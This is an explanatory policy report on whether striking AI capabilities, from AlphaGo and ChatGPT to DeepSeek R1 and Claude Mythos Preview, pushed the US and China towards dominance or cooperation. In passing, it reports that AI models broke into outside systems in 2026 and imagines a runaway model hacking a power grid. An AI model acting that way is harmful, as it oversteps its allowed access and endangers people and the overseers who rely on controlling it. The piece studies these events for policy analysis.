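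Aguirre argues that if China built AGI anyway, it would probably lose control of the system and so gain little. He also thinks countries could enforce a shared limit because only a few companies make the specialised chips. The limit he proposes would still need China's agreement eventually, but the research could begin without it.

Some people who disagree with him about AGI also support part of that research. Hastings-Woodhouse includes a verification project among her safety features, and the Harrises want a superintelligence project to develop tamper-proof chips that could enforce an agreement even if neither side trusts the other. They expect this to take years under normal conditions, so a government that might want an agreement later would have to start funding the work well before negotiations began.

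## Did visible AI capabilities push states towards dominance rather than cooperation?

Striking AI capabilities have repeatedly spurred governments to act, but have not consistently pushed states towards dominance. Some of the best-known moves in the AI race came before the capability that supposedly caused them. GPT-4 and the hacking incidents of 2026 also led governments to cooperate, although their agreements were much weaker than their measures to get ahead.

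### Testing the claim

The claim is that officials notice a striking AI capability, read it as a threat from a rival, and then choose dominance over cooperation. States pursuing dominance seek a lead in AI large enough to dictate terms to rivals, while those pursuing cooperation seek shared limits, testing or information. In this account, the cause is salience, meaning how visible and striking a capability is to officials and the public, regardless of its strategic importance. A program that beats a champion at a board game can alarm a government more than a better way of making chips, even if the chips matter more.

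Each step should leave evidence. If the capability drew officials' attention, their new policies should come long enough afterwards to have been written in response. If officials saw it as a threat from a rival, official documents should give that as a reason. And if visible capabilities favour dominance, governments should move more strongly towards dominance than cooperation after the same event.

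| Capability | Moves to get ahead | Moves to cooperate | Fit with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol (March 2016) and Ke Jie (May 2017) | China's national AI plan, July 2017 | Passages on international rules in the same plan | Partial: China was already planning, but AlphaGo probably raised AI's priority |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023) | Tighter US chip controls, October 2023 | Bletchley summit, November 2023; US–China talks, May 2024 | Poor: the main chip controls came first, in October 2022 |
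| DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | Trump's order on AI "dominance", January 2025; the US refusal to sign in Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries sign the Paris declaration | Poor: Trump had set his course before R1 caused alarm |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) and break-ins by AI models (summer 2026) | US national security memorandum, June 2026 | US–China talks; Paris Call and UN appeal, November 2026 | Partial: governments moved in both directions |

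### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game that began in China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, a Chinese player who was then ranked first in the world, three games to none. Six weeks later China's State Council issued its national AI plan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo the country's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

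The six weeks between Ke Jie's defeat and China's AI plan were too short to write a national strategy. China's science minister had said in March 2017 that the government was already drafting one, and a major 2015 policy on the internet economy had included AI before either match. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more plausible influence because it came 16 months before the plan, and it probably made an existing interest more urgent.

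The reasons given in the plan point to other governments as much as to Google. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and noted that the main developed countries were making it a national strategy. The Obama White House had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. The State Council also wanted to work with other countries on AI rules, and its goal for 2030, though ambitious, did not extend to dictating terms to them.

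Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to the publication of China's plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen sponsored an article in *The Atlantic* in which it and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces. These Americans were reacting to a government document with a target date, so fear of a race can evidently spread without a new demonstration of AI capabilities.

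### ChatGPT, chip controls and Bletchley

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, too late for either to have caused the most important American measure against Chinese AI. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Three weeks before that, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had already said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

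OpenAI's GPT-3, an earlier and less famous model, might have pushed the United States towards dominance. Transformer reports that the 2020 model had already impressed specialists, and that worries about AGI partly drove US export controls on China. It cites a *Wired* investigation that traced the controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Washington research centre and the White House science office. This would partly support the claim that visible capabilities pushed states towards dominance, but those capabilities would have needed to impress only a few dozen experts. The Commerce Department's public reasons for the controls were also different, citing China's weapons programmes, military modernisation and human-rights abuses.

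The United States tightened the controls on 17 October 2023, seven months after GPT-4. The change mainly closed a gap that had let Nvidia design slightly weaker chips and legally sell them to China. Officials would probably have wanted to close the gap even without ChatGPT, though ChatGPT had made the chips far more valuable. According to Transformer, senior administration officials also became more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, and increasingly saw chips as the way to stop China from building it first.

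The turn to cooperation fits the timing better. In June 2023, less than three months after GPT-4's release, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced AI. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

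On timing alone, GPT-4 would be better evidence that visible AI capabilities push states towards cooperation than towards dominance. But the Bletchley declaration had much less force than the chip controls. It did not oblige anyone to test or delay a model, while a company that breaks the controls can be prosecuted.

This difference appears in every later episode, and it has two possible explanations. Governments may care more about getting ahead than about cooperating. Getting ahead is also much easier, because Washington can restrict chip exports by itself but needs Beijing's consent for a shared limit. Weak agreements are therefore only modest evidence that governments prefer dominance.

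### DeepSeek and the Paris summit

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Donald Trump returned to office the same day and cancelled Biden's main order on AI, as his party had promised the previous July. On 23 January he ordered a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Wider alarm about R1 came on 27 January, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry.

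Dominance was already American policy when R1 drew political attention, so the model's capabilities did not cause that policy, though they did provide an argument for it. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, used R1 to defend a decision Trump had already made. Transformer quotes him as saying that R1 showed the race was very competitive and that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO".

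France and India hosted the next AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. DeepSeek had released R1 three weeks earlier, but the retreat from the cooperation begun at Bletchley had other sources. The French organisers had named the meeting the "AI Action Summit" in 2024, shifting attention from safety towards investment and use, and Vance's speech followed the position Trump had taken in his first week.

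R1 may have had more influence on export policy. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. By July it had decided to let the sales resume. The administration's new AI Action Plan was about winning the race, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger this decision caused among Washington's national-security experts. If Trump's officials had concluded from R1 that they should seek dominance above all, they would hardly have allowed the sales again within three months.

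### Mythos, the break-ins and talks with China

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over the summer OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies reported that their models had broken into outside systems. People could now see a danger that had still been a forecast when ChatGPT showed them a useful product.

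Safety warnings had achieved less before there was an incident. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That day, six companies signed the White House Accord, which Basu describes as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The link between a visible event and an official response is unusually clear here, and the response was about safety, though the companies would largely police themselves.

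Trump continued to pursue dominance after Mythos Preview appeared. In his national security memorandum two months later, he still sought a lasting lead, and in September he rejected a slowdown. But over the same months, his administration began talking to China about AI.

The two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety when Trump visited Beijing in May. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who led the American side, had written on X only weeks earlier that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published after the visit, specialists described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

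On 20 September Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Such a channel could be useful if, for example, a runaway American model broke into a Chinese power company, because Chinese officials would otherwise have to guess whether the US government was attacking them. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In that case too, a frightening event led rivals to cooperate.

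During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to the incident channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session, a few days earlier, took place within their trade negotiations, where officials were also discussing tariffs. AI could therefore become something to bargain with in a trade deal. The Americans kept export controls on chips, their strongest tool, out of the AI talks (Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026)).

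The summit's results disappointed many observers. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes CNN's judgement that it "produced little substance". Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", which CNN took as a complaint about American efforts to contain China. According to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". They did not agree on any limits to the technology.

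A government that wanted dominance would also have good reason to attend talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former American officials' view that the dialogue could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Concessions would be stronger evidence of cooperation, but neither side had made any by early December.

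The United States planned to go further. On 11 November Bessent said the American delegation would make AI a focus of its talks with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and that he hoped to exchange methods for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Later that month Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a bigger step than an incident channel, which is used only after something has gone wrong.

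Other countries also pressed for cooperation. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

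Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call. The countries most eager for rules may be those with the least chance of dominating. If so, their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how the two leading powers respond to a striking capability. Each leading power has also built its own group. Trump's Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains, has more than two dozen member countries as well as the European Union. In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Members of each group cooperate with one another, partly to compete with the other group.

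### Whose capability was it?

The four episodes suggest that a government's reaction depends on who has the capability and what it seems to show. When the system was foreign, as AlphaGo was to China and R1 was to the United States, politicians talked about catching up or staying ahead. The US government's response to the American systems ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Mythos Preview included more discussion of accidents and misuse. China's leaders saw ChatGPT as a foreign success, and within months the Politburo had called for work on general AI.

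This is a guess based on a handful of cases, which are famous partly because important policies followed them. Other striking capabilities had no such effect. When DeepMind's AlphaFold made a breakthrough in 2020 in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years, no great power announced a race to match it. If a Chinese laboratory built a model far better at hacking than any American one, and the US government then turned from talks towards seeking dominance, that would support the idea.

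### Securing the nation or securing humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears offered a more general explanation of why governments might choose dominance. In his 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, he examined why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to everyone. He built on securitisation theory, which holds that calling something a threat to survival has an effect only if the speaker has authority and the audience accepts exceptional measures. The number of deaths does not determine the response. Flu kills thousands of Americans every winter without prompting exceptional measures, while the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, led to two wars.

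Anyone who presents something as a threat also has to say what needs protecting. This is usually the nation, but scholars speak of macrosecuritisation when it is something larger, such as humanity. A president who warns that AI could let China dominate America is trying to protect the nation, while one who warns that AI could escape everyone's control is trying to protect humanity. Sears found that when the two descriptions of a danger compete, governments tend to act on the national one. They then pursue strength, secrecy and speed, although the shared danger calls for restraint, inspections and openness.

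His leading example was the atomic bomb, a highly visible new capability. In June 1946 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first and objected to losing its veto over punishments. Each government feared being the weaker one during the transition, and the plan failed.

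Sears studied ten attempts to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to all humanity, including attempts on climate change, biodiversity and AI. Some succeeded at least in part, such as those on the ozone hole, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons. In those cases the great powers had less to lose. No country expected the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer to bring it global dominance, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs. AI promises both wealth and military power, so it seems closer to nuclear weapons than to refrigerants.

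A weakness of the theory is that rivalry between states could cause both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate. If so, describing AI as a shared danger would do little to change what governments do, because their language would mostly be a result of the rivalry. Sears's ten cases are also too few, and too different from one another, to separate the effect of language from the effect of power.

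National security can also be a reason to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Self-interest was reason enough to do this, since a stolen or rogue Soviet missile could have hit an American city. The incident channel of 2026 is based on the same kind of self-interest.

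### What the bomb's history suggests

In a 2026 article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, Matthew Rendall built on Sears's work to study how nuclear weapons came to stay. He gives two reasons in his summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*.

The first is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control when it has just appeared, but people do not yet agree on how dangerous it is. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it. In the 1940s leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some called for a world government. Rendall writes that Harry Truman was only half persuaded and that Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

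The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the next one much worse. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year. The risk over a president's four-year term would be about 4%, which is easy to leave to a successor, but over a century it would be about 63%. Each generation gets most of the benefits and passes much of the risk on to later ones.

Surveys during and after the Cold War found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizeable chance of killing them. Yet most did not list it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed distant compared with unemployment or inflation, and they did not think they could do anything about it.

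Rendall thinks something similar could happen with AI. If each new model carried a small risk from misalignment but would bring a large profit if nothing went wrong, companies and governments might always be tempted to build one more. Rendall suggests that alignment may be a long and untidy process and that a solution might not last, whereas many people expect the danger to pass once researchers solve alignment.

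His argument partly reverses the original claim about salience. Attention to AI may be less of a problem than people noticing its abilities long before its worst dangers. Anyone who uses a chatbot can see its abilities, but nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over superintelligence without risking a real one. Smaller accidents might make the dangers more visible. The break-ins of 2026 did so to some extent, and they happened while AI's role in armies and economies was still developing.

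But a still more visible danger could have the opposite effect. Rendall and his co-authors think policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, which lowers the risk of a preventive war. That would change if one country could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. The threats from the technology and from the rival would then both be obvious, and leaders might have only weeks to decide which mattered more.

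### A forecast that could make itself come true

Critics of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argue that it helps create the race it predicts, because each official it persuades makes a national AI project more likely. His language also favours the nation over humanity. The essays mention "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and they usually present China, rather than superintelligence, as the threat to survival.

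The critics also argue from Aschenbrenner's own estimates. If AGI needs trillions of dollars and a national mobilisation, few countries could build it, and those countries could avoid that expense by agreeing not to. A moratorium would then be easier to arrange than if any company could build AGI cheaply. Aschenbrenner barely considers this option. The critics say his call for mobilisation could bring the danger closer by persuading governments to fund AGI development they might otherwise have put off.

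In June 2026, researchers at Cambridge University published the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a collection of essays against treating AI as a contest that only one superpower can win. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors argue that this idea is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

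There is a little direct evidence that American rhetoric about AI affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it illustrates how talk of a race in one country could weaken the people in the other who oppose one.

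So far, the essays have mostly not brought about the race they predicted. Two and a half years after they appeared, the United States had not started Aschenbrenner's project, and public evidence did not show the Chinese government racing to AGI. DeepSeek's founder had set out to build AGI before *Situational Awareness* appeared. Any change in how officials think could still take years to show in budgets, and American and Chinese leaders may be reacting to intelligence that outsiders cannot see.

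Supporters of a race can fairly reply that staying silent about a real threat does not remove it. Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939 was clearly an attempt at securitisation. He warned that a new kind of bomb was possible and hinted that Germany might be working on one. Germany turned out to be far from success, but the warning was reasonable because nobody in Washington could have known that in 1939, and a German bomb without an American one would have been a catastrophe.

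The same history also supports the critics, because the project that began with that warning continued after the German threat had gone. A government can reduce this danger by regularly asking for evidence about the rival and by choosing measures, such as better protection against theft, that make sense whether or not a race exists.

### Other causes of the race

The rivalry between the United States and China is older than modern AI and explains several events better than any AI demonstration does. In 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the US government stopped Intel from selling chips for a Chinese supercomputer because it suspected that China used such machines for nuclear weapons work. The national security strategy that Trump published in December 2017 named China as a challenger to American power in general. The chip controls of 2022 grew out of this rivalry, and Washington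 would probably still have restricted China's access to chips if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

The change of administration in January 2025 best explains that winter's events. Biden and Trump both wanted to stay ahead of China and knew about the same models. But Biden combined chip controls with safety tests and summits, while Trump at first rejected most of the safety agenda and later allowed China to buy better chips. Some of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. One, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer. Officials who think this way can see the same capabilities as their predecessors and reach a different conclusion about how to win.

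The effect of company lobbying is harder to separate from that of AI capabilities, because companies cite new capabilities when they lobby. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how technology firms used the idea of a race with China to get the policies they wanted. One of the co-authors set out much of its evidence in an article for Transformer. In 2018, for example, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to senators after a scandal over Facebook's handling of users' data, he told them that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

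Defence suppliers had a more direct interest. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These sums are consistent with the lobbying explanation but do not prove it, because officials worried about China would have asked for more money anyway.

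Companies also used the race to oppose safety rules. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, giving other reasons. In 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on the AI Action Plan and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks said that in Washington you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

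The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from others. The research on lobbying also has funding ties to the groups it covers. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has supported RAND and a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and both appear in Transformer's account of how officials came to fear a race. Transformer discloses this, and it is somewhat more credible because it criticises organisations that share its funder.

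Lobbying is a better explanation for why China came up in almost every debate about AI than for which policies governments chose. Anthropic and Nvidia both had reasons to want American leadership, but Anthropic cited China to argue for strict chip controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Biden mostly followed advice like Anthropic's, and Trump increasingly followed advice like Nvidia's, even as Chinese models improved.
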